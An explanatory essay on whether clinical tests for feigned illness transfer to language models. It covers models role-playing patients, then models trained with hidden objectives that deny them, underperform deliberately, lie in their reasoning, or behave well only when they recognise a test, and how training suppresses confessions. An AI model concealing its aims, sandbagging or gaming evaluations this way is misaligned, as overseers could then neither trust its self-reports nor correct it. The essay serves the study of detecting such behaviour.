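Suppose every patient in an invented group has six of nine symptoms nearly every day (rated 3) and the other three not at all (rated 0), but the missing three differ from patient to patient. Each patient's total is 18, and if every symptom is missing equally often, the average rating for each item is 2. A model that answers 2 to every item reproduces these averages and the total of 18, but its answers don't resemble any patient's. It reports nine symptoms instead of six and never gives the highest rating. Its answer sheets are also identical, whereas two patients with entirely different missing symptoms would differ by 18 points when the differences on each item are added up.

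Information theory sets a limit on how varied the answers can be:

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π)

Here H(X) is the variety of whole answer sheets, measured in bits. I(Π; X) is the information the answers carry about the prompt Π, and H(Xₖ | Π) is the randomness left in the answer to item k once the prompt is fixed. A model's answer sheets can therefore differ only because the prompts differ or because individual answers are random.

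With a fixed prompt, a model's answer sheets vary only through the randomness of single answers. This randomness averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item for the models, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real respondents with the same totals. On a nine-item questionnaire, 0.29 bits per item is equivalent to about six equally likely answer sheets (2⁹ˣ⁰·²⁹ ≈ 6), and 0.73 bits to just under 100. The equivalent range for real respondents is roughly 1,300 to 12,500.

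More detailed prompts added less variety than they could have. The researchers gave the models 400 different client descriptions from a published counselling simulator, enough for every client to answer differently. Only 43% to 68% of the answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for people. Larger models in the same family did not reliably give more varied answers. For three models, step-by-step reasoning brought the totals much closer to the severity in the prompt, but the answers remained too uniform.

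### What the detection strategies would find

No published study appears to have compared unlikely and amplified strategies on the answers of language models. *The Average Patient* provides the nearest evidence, three scores derived from real people's answers to the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. The table gives Cohen's d between each model and real respondents with the same totals. A positive value means the model scored higher, as a faker would.

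| What the score measures | Strategy it resembles | PHQ-9: range (median) | GAD-7: range (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual each answer is | Rare symptoms (unlikely) | −0.17 to 0.37 (−0.02) | −0.29 to 0.21 (0.08) |
| How unusual each pair of prominent symptoms is | Symptom combinations (unlikely) | −0.07 to 0.94 (0.25) | 0.00 to 0.67 (0.21) |
| Share of reported symptoms with the highest rating | Symptom severity (amplified) | −1.01 to −0.60 (−0.76) | −0.82 to −0.60 (about −0.7) |

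We cannot tell from these figures which group of strategies works better. Both questionnaires list only common symptoms of one kind of disorder, so they contain no bizarre symptoms for a rare-symptom scale to count. Matching people on their totals also removes most of what an amplified scale measures. The negative severity scores are partly a result of arithmetic, because a person who reports six symptoms must give all of them the top rating to reach a total of 18, while a person who reports nine can reach it without any top ratings.

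**Severity.** Without matching, the models did overstate their illness. Their median totals were 12 when told they had mild depression (the questionnaire's band is 5–9), 17 for moderate (10–14), 21 for moderately severe (15–19) and 25 for severe (20–27). Two models exceeded the mild band more than 90% of the time even when they received only a description of a mildly disrupted daily life, with no severity label. The high totals are therefore probably not due only to the label "mild depression", which might have been interpreted as a diagnosed illness, for which a total of at least 10 is usual.

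A severity scale might not catch this. The psychologist sees a total of 17, which many honest patients score, but doesn't see that the prompt said "moderate". Someone using a model to appear severely ill would not even be exceeding the severity they intended.

Reporting almost every symptom looks like indiscriminate endorsement, but detecting that requires a test covering many disorders. On broader questionnaires, the models left out symptoms that did not fit the condition they were playing. When they played people with distressing bodily symptoms, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% among real respondents with the same totals. On a wide-ranging test, a model playing a depressed patient might therefore report every depressive symptom and little else.

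The fainting result is also a bad sign for rare-symptom scales. These scales catch unprepared fakers because fakers claim symptoms that patients seldom report. The models made the opposite mistake, so a count of rare symptoms might make them look more honest than some patients.

**Stereotypes.** Nobody appears to have given models playing patients a scale of erroneous stereotypes such as Ds. Their stereotyped answers would not necessarily raise their scores, because the scale depends on mistaken beliefs and the models mostly reported symptoms that really are typical. They did exaggerate one well-known feature of depression, thoughts of death or self-harm. At totals from 15 to 24, between 60% and 100% of each model's answer sheets reported such thoughts, compared with 43% of real ones. The models' totals were slightly higher on average, which probably explains only a little of the gap.

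The prediction that models would get the links between symptoms wrong has more support. Among real people with the same total score, those who slept badly were slightly more likely to report being tired (a correlation of 0.08), and those who concentrated poorly tended to report less low mood (−0.22). The models' median correlations for these pairs were −0.03 and −0.04. The researchers also compared all 36 correlations between pairs of items, in the models' answers and in samples of real people, with those in the full survey. Agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.77 for the real samples and from 0.13 to 0.61 for the models, and 16 of the 17 models did worse than the real samples.

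A test could exploit such errors, but a single link this weak is little help in judging one person, so a developer would need many links or stronger ones.

### Models compared with people who fake

A model that plays a patient differs slightly from a faker because its instructions contain no reason to deceive. *The Average Patient* includes both roles, using a public data set from Boskovic and Giromini. In their study, 69 university students with a genuine injury completed a questionnaire of 20 post-traumatic symptoms. Another 39 students, who were uninjured, faked an injury to reduce their tuition fees.

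The human fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be due to chance on this measure. Models playing genuinely injured students gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. A classifier separated 16 of the 17 models from the injured students but could not detect the human fakers. Because the groups were small, this failure is only weak evidence that the fakers were indistinguishable from injured students. It does suggest that ordinary students, who can draw on their own bad days, can distribute symptoms more naturally than a model does.

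The data set came with an index of over-reporting that counts extreme answers to rarely endorsed items. It flagged 12% of the injured students and 5% of the human fakers, so it did worse than chance at detecting faking in this sample. For 14 of the models, it flagged none of the simulated patients. The models gave moderate ratings to too many symptoms, an error the index does not measure.

When the researchers asked the models to fake, 15 of the 17 raised both their totals and their share of "extremely" answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, the total rose by 24 points out of 80 and the share of "extremely" answers by 71 percentage points. The human fakers raised neither. A severity scale might therefore catch a model told to fake but miss the same model told to be a patient, in which case the wording of a request would matter as much as the model's knowledge.

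Some results in the faking role may not reflect skill at faking, because the model may have declined or misinterpreted the role. GPT-5.4-mini answered as an uninjured student in 22 of 59 attempts. GPT-5-mini raised its total by 29 points with minimal reasoning, but with more reasoning it also answered as an uninjured student.

Warnings about validity checks had little effect on how many depressive symptoms the models reported, lowering the average by no more than 0.37 symptoms out of nine for any model. By contrast, a warning clearly lowered the depression scores of the Spanish students who faked the effects of a traffic accident.

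ChatGPT 3.5 has also taken the MMPI-2, a full questionnaire with validity scales. Researchers collected 114 answer sheets from it and 114 from people, with instructions either to fake depression or to answer honestly. Both the chatbot and the people succeeded in appearing depressed, and the validity scales identified the faked answers from both, although the two groups' results differed significantly. This is the most direct evidence that existing tests can detect faking by a model, but it concerns an old model and one familiar disorder. It also doesn't show whether the unlikely or the amplified scales contributed more to detection.

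### Prompting and training

In all these comparisons, the researchers prompted the model with a description of a person, and the model answered from what it had learned in training. The clinical literature mostly describes typical patients and averages. It rarely includes individual patients' complete answers, which would show how a patient's answers relate to one another.

Adding real answers to the prompt made the models' answers somewhat more varied. With a one-line description, the median model's answers had 16% of the variety of real respondents' answers. Telling the model that people with the same severity differ raised this to 29%, and showing it five real answer sheets raised it to 48%. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise found that including real answer sheets in the prompt still left a gap between their simulated employees and real ones.

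*The Average Patient* also gave five models a complete symptom profile from a real person and had them express it in an interview. This recovered half to two-thirds of the variety in the original profiles. The models tended to make occasional symptoms sound more frequent than the profile stated, so a model can distort a realistic set of answers even when it is given one.

Training a model on many patients' answer sheets is a different approach, because it could teach the joint distribution itself. A language model produces its answers one after another, each depending on those before it. Any joint distribution can be written in that form:

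P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

So nothing about how a language model produces text prevents it from matching patients' answers perfectly. If a model did match them perfectly, no scoring of the answers alone could detect it. Training on a realistic amount of data may or may not bring a model close to that.

No published study appears to have trained a language model on patients' answers to symptom questionnaires and then compared its answers with those of other patients. Results from opinion surveys are mixed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which training on survey data made simulated respondents more accurate. It also cites a study in which neither prompting nor training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, and one by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers'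 views were too strongly correlated across questions, even after further training.

With real people's answers to work from, a simple statistical model can do about as well as a language model. On a scale that combines several kinds of similarity to the real employees, the best language model Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested scored 0.81. A statistical model with no knowledge of language, using only other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The same employees' real answers scored 0.89.

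*The Average Patient* fitted a statistical model to the PHQ-9 answers of 20,685 adults and used it to generate new answer sheets. These were as varied as the answers of later survey respondents, and a classifier that weighed the items separately could not tell them apart. But the model assumed that a single underlying severity explains all the links between symptoms, so it missed some of the real links. Its agreement with the survey's correlations was 0.40, below the range for real samples. A check based on combinations of answers could therefore still have detected the generated sheets when every item-by-item check failed.

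Public survey data make this kind of modelling easy for a short depression questionnaire. The standard feigning tests are commercial and restricted, and the researchers found only one public simulation study with answers to individual items. Anyone training a model to answer those tests as patients do would first need to obtain many patients' answer sheets.

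## Do the two strategies work on what a model says about itself?

With enough patients' answer sheets, researchers can check whether a model answers like a patient. They can't do this for a model's answers about its own values or behaviour, because nobody has identified a group of models known to report these honestly. Without such a group, neither unlikely nor amplified presentation can separate honest self-descriptions from dishonest ones. Researchers can still compare a model's self-descriptions with its behaviour. The two often disagree, but the self-descriptions may be mistaken rather than dishonest.

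### Hiding a problem instead of inventing one

A person who feigns illness claims problems they don't have, whereas the main worry with language models is that a model will conceal something real, such as an aim its developers never intended. Psychologists call such concealment in people under-reporting and use separate validity scales for it, such as the MMPI-2's L scale.

Under-reporting symptoms is easier than feigning them. Someone feigning depression has to decide which symptoms to report and how severe to make them, while someone hiding depression can say no to every symptom, as many healthy people would.

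Coaching also seems to help people hide symptoms more than it helps them feign symptoms. *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms* (Berry, Baer and Wetter, 1995) tested college students who were offered incentives to hide symptoms on the MMPI-2. Some students learned nothing about the validity scales, some received general information, and others received details. The under-reporting scales distinguished the uninformed students from students who answered normally, but worked much less well against both informed groups. At least one scale, Wsd, which measures socially desirable answers, showed promising resistance to coaching. Most coached feigners in the experiments described earlier were still caught. The comparison is loose, because most college students have few serious symptoms to hide, and concealing a real disorder might be harder.

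### The missing reference group

The developers of Fp had psychiatric inpatients' answers, so they could choose items that inpatients rarely endorsed. An equivalent scale for language models would require answers from many models that had reported their values and habits truthfully, as confirmed by other means. A developer could then work out which answers honest models rarely give and how many virtues they usually claim.

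Norms from people cannot replace the missing norms for language models. "I have never lost my temper" is an improbable claim for a person, so it would suit a scale for detecting people who exaggerate their virtues, but a language model might say it truthfully. "I have never given anyone bad advice" is improbable for both people and models, but someone would still have to find out how often honest models say it.

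Collecting enough independent models would also be difficult. Testing a hundred copies of one model is closer to testing one person a hundred times than to testing a hundred patients, and versions that share most of their training are not fully independent either.

### Models with a planted trait

The nearest substitute is a model that researchers have trained to have a known trait, often called a model organism. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores another model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of investigators, who did not know the objective, found it using auditing tools.

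Simply asking the model would have revealed little. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a replica based on Llama 3.3 70B with 100 general questions about its behaviour. Its answers revealed 2 of its 52 known behaviours. The researchers then attached an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights they had trained on other models to make them describe their planted behaviours. With the adapter, the replica's answers revealed 16 of the behaviours, but never the objective connecting them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

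Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Many readily confessed at first. To stop this, the researchers had an automated interrogator try to extract confessions, rewrote the answers that gave the behaviour away, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. The models then confessed much less often, even when asked questions not used in training. Confessions fell further when the training also penalised the original admissions.

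A model with no hidden loyalty to Russia would also deny having one. If a loyal model and an ordinary one give the same denial, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the denial provides little evidence either way.

A confession is not conclusive evidence either. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by shifting the models' internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, but the models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have. An automated investigator identified the real hidden behaviour in 22% of its attempts with this tool and 36% without it.

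Introspection adapters cause similar false confessions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested eight models, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. With the introspection adapter, 59% of all answers described a distinctive behaviour that had not been planted. Training a separate adapter for each model reduced this to 29%. On the model with no planted behaviour, most of the introspection adapter's wrong answers described invented quirks. Every model used to train that adapter had a planted behaviour, so it may have learned to report one even when none exists.

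Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately on tests. With the adapter, 33% of these models' answers described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 16% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

### A known trait does not prove a lie

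Even when researchers know what they trained a model to say, they may not know whether it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue and be lying, but it might instead have come to treat the false statement as true, or have learned the answer as a reflex. *Did you lie?* examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

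They therefore trained 13 new models whose reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer, reveals the hidden belief. One assumes that every user is a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model's reasoning refers to the user as female and its translation uses feminine endings. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it, and then does so in its answer.

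Cooney and colleagues also ask control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age or hair colour. The trained model has no secret about these, so its denials should be honest. Together with the questions about the secret, the control questions provide honest and dishonest denials from the same model in the same format, which is a small step towards a reference group.

But the researchers could include only models whose hidden belief they had a way to detect. A model that concealed its belief in its reasoning as well as in its answers would not qualify as a verified liar. Known-groups studies of malingering have the same weakness.

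### What each strategy would look for

To detect concealment, an unlikely-presentation scale would use denials that no honest model should make, such as the invented item "I never change a correct answer just because a user objects." If testing has shown that all models of this kind sometimes change correct answers for that reason, a model that agrees with the item is making a false claim.

An amplified-presentation scale would use ordinary claims of virtue, such as "I try to be fair" and "I admit when I am unsure." An honest model might well make any one of these claims, but a model would look suspicious if it claimed 40 virtues out of 40 and answered "always" to every one.

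Existing evidence suggests that both scales would flag ordinary models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every school and university subject they asked about, although its actual rate varied by subject. The other models also almost always denied that they would do this. Such a denial should be unlikely from an honest model, but it was the usual answer, and if nearly all models give it, it cannot show which of them are concealing something.

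Claims of virtue are similarly hard to interpret, because high scores may reflect normal assistant training, whether or not a particular model has anything to hide. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after the training that makes them into assistants. The trained versions described themselves as more agreeable, more open (by about one and a half standard deviations) and less neurotic (by about one). Their answers on the main personality traits also varied about 40% less when the researchers repeated the questions.

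One way to create a comparison is to tell a model to exaggerate its virtues. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* describes a 2026 experiment in which models answered questionnaires as various invented people, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The difference between the two sets of answers measures how far a model can improve its image on request. Even the answers given under instructions to be honest may not be honest, because a trained model may give flattering answers without being asked.

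The same experiment compared ordinary rating scales with forced choices between two statements matched for desirability. Forced choices would prevent a model from claiming every virtue at once, the behaviour an amplified scale is designed to detect. They might make the answers more informative, but someone would still need to know which choices an honest model makes.

### Would training remove both signals?

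Training could remove most of the difference between honest and concealing models if it rewards both for the same answers. Suppose 30% of honest models and 80% of concealing ones agree with an item claiming an improbable virtue. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.7. Training then closes 90% of the distance between each group's rate and 100%:

honest models: 30 + 0.9 × 70 = 93%

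concealing models: 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 98%

The likelihood ratio for agreement falls to 98/93, or about 1.05. Disagreement is still informative, since 7% of honest models disagree compared with 2% of concealing ones, but it is rare in both groups. The same calculation applies to a single improbable denial and to each item in a longer list of virtues, so neither strategy has an obvious advantage.

A human faker has to learn which answers look suspicious and then avoid them, but training can produce the preferred answers directly, even in a model that has learned nothing about validity scales. The effect can extend to new questions, as it did in the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess.

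Training can also make models more honest about themselves. Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The models were then more likely to confess hidden objectives given in their instructions. Li measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 only if every hidden objective produces a confession and every confession is true. The score was 0.98 after this training and 0 without it. However, models may find it harder to report an objective that they acquired in training and that nobody stated to them.

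### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

The reported-versus-observed strategy is the easiest to transfer from the clinic to language models. A psychologist may see a person for only an hour or two, but researchers can test a model in thousands of situations and record what it does.

Han and colleagues compared 12 trained models' answers to questionnaires on personality and self-regulation with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, a model gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with an opposing opinion from a user. Other tasks measured social bias and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The researchers used studies of people to predict how each trait should relate to each task.

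Only about 24% of these relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of the significant ones were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Of all the predicted relationships, significant or not, 82% were in the predicted direction for Qwen3 235B and 68% for GPT-4o. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

The researchers also told models to be agreeable. In their main analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received this instruction by about 52 (e³·⁹⁵), while the same increase in giving way to users' opinions multiplied them by only 1.03 (e⁰·⁰³). The instruction changed how the models described themselves far more clearly than how they behaved.

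These mismatches do not necessarily mean that the models' statements are false. Calling itself considerate does not imply that a model will keep or change its opinion on a moral dilemma. The predictions came from human psychology, and a trait might be linked to different behaviour in a model. The separate analyses of each model also relied on differences between its repeated runs, and these differences may have been too small to reveal a relationship.

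Blandfort and Pawar avoided much of this difficulty by measuring how models behaved and asking the models to predict that behaviour. Their nine sets of tests covered, among other things, giving in to users, lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking rules. They studied nine models but counted 12, because they tested three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

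For each kind of situation in a test, such as questions on one academic subject, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way and asked it to predict that rate. They then correlated the predicted and measured rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means the predictions don't track the measured rates. The table gives average correlations with the behaviour of the model under study.

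| What the question included | The model's answers about itself | The model's answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

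Models consistently made more favorable predictions when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. Across the six sets of tests in which a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. When the test measured ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

This gap resembles an amplified presentation. Researchers can measure it by asking the same model both questions, but they would still need a group of honest models to decide how large a gap is suspicious. If ordinary assistant training makes models describe themselves too favourably, a gap of 15 points may be typical even of honest models.

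### Ignorance or deceit?

A person who claims to be restless can usually tell whether they are fidgeting, but a model may have no comparable access to its own habits. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of how it behaves, and suggest that its answers come from a general picture of AI assistants. In their experiment, models' predictions from the exact questions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25 on average) as with their own (0.27).

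Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a way to admit bad behaviour indirectly. In a list experiment, a respondent reports only how many statements on a list are true, without saying which ones. People sometimes admit things this way that they would deny if asked directly. The method did not improve the models' answers where direct questions had failed, which makes simple embarrassment, or a trained equivalent of it, a less likely explanation for those failures. But Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

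Experiments with planted behaviours suggest that a model can contain information about its behaviour without using it in ordinary self-descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues found that a model reported its planted behaviours more than twice as often when they added just one fixed set of numbers to the activity in a single layer. They concluded that adapters mostly bring out information that is already in the model.

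Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of a model while training it to switch to French whenever a code word appeared, then trained a reporting adapter for each. With the two earliest versions, which had barely learned to switch, at most 8% of questions got a correct report. Once the model had largely learned the behaviour, more than half did. If the adapter had only been repeating its training examples, it should have done as well with the early versions. But a habit planted this way is unusually distinct, and a model may contain much less usable information about how often it gives in to users on different subjects.

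The question "Does the model know?" may therefore have no single answer. An adapter may extract information that the model could not have used when it answered, so a false answer from the model followed by a correct one from the adapter does not prove deceit. The model that denied knowing the user's gender is a clearer case of deceit, because in its reasoning it mentioned the gender, used it and planned the denial.

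### When the model recognises the test

Reported-versus-observed comparisons also depend on a model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that can recognise a test may behave well until the test ends. Its favourable description of itself will then match what researchers observe, and they will find nothing wrong.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, it will break the rule in about 20 of the remaining 100. Researchers will measure a rate of 2%, and if the model predicts 2%, it will look honest and self-aware, even though it breaks the rule ten times as often in real use.

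Several of the newest models in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment behaved almost uniformly well when tested as agents. The researchers left many of these results out of their correlations because the behaviour varied too little to predict. They could not tell whether the models were reliably well behaved or had recognised the tests. Evidence from real use, or from tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, is the equivalent of observing a patient on a ward.
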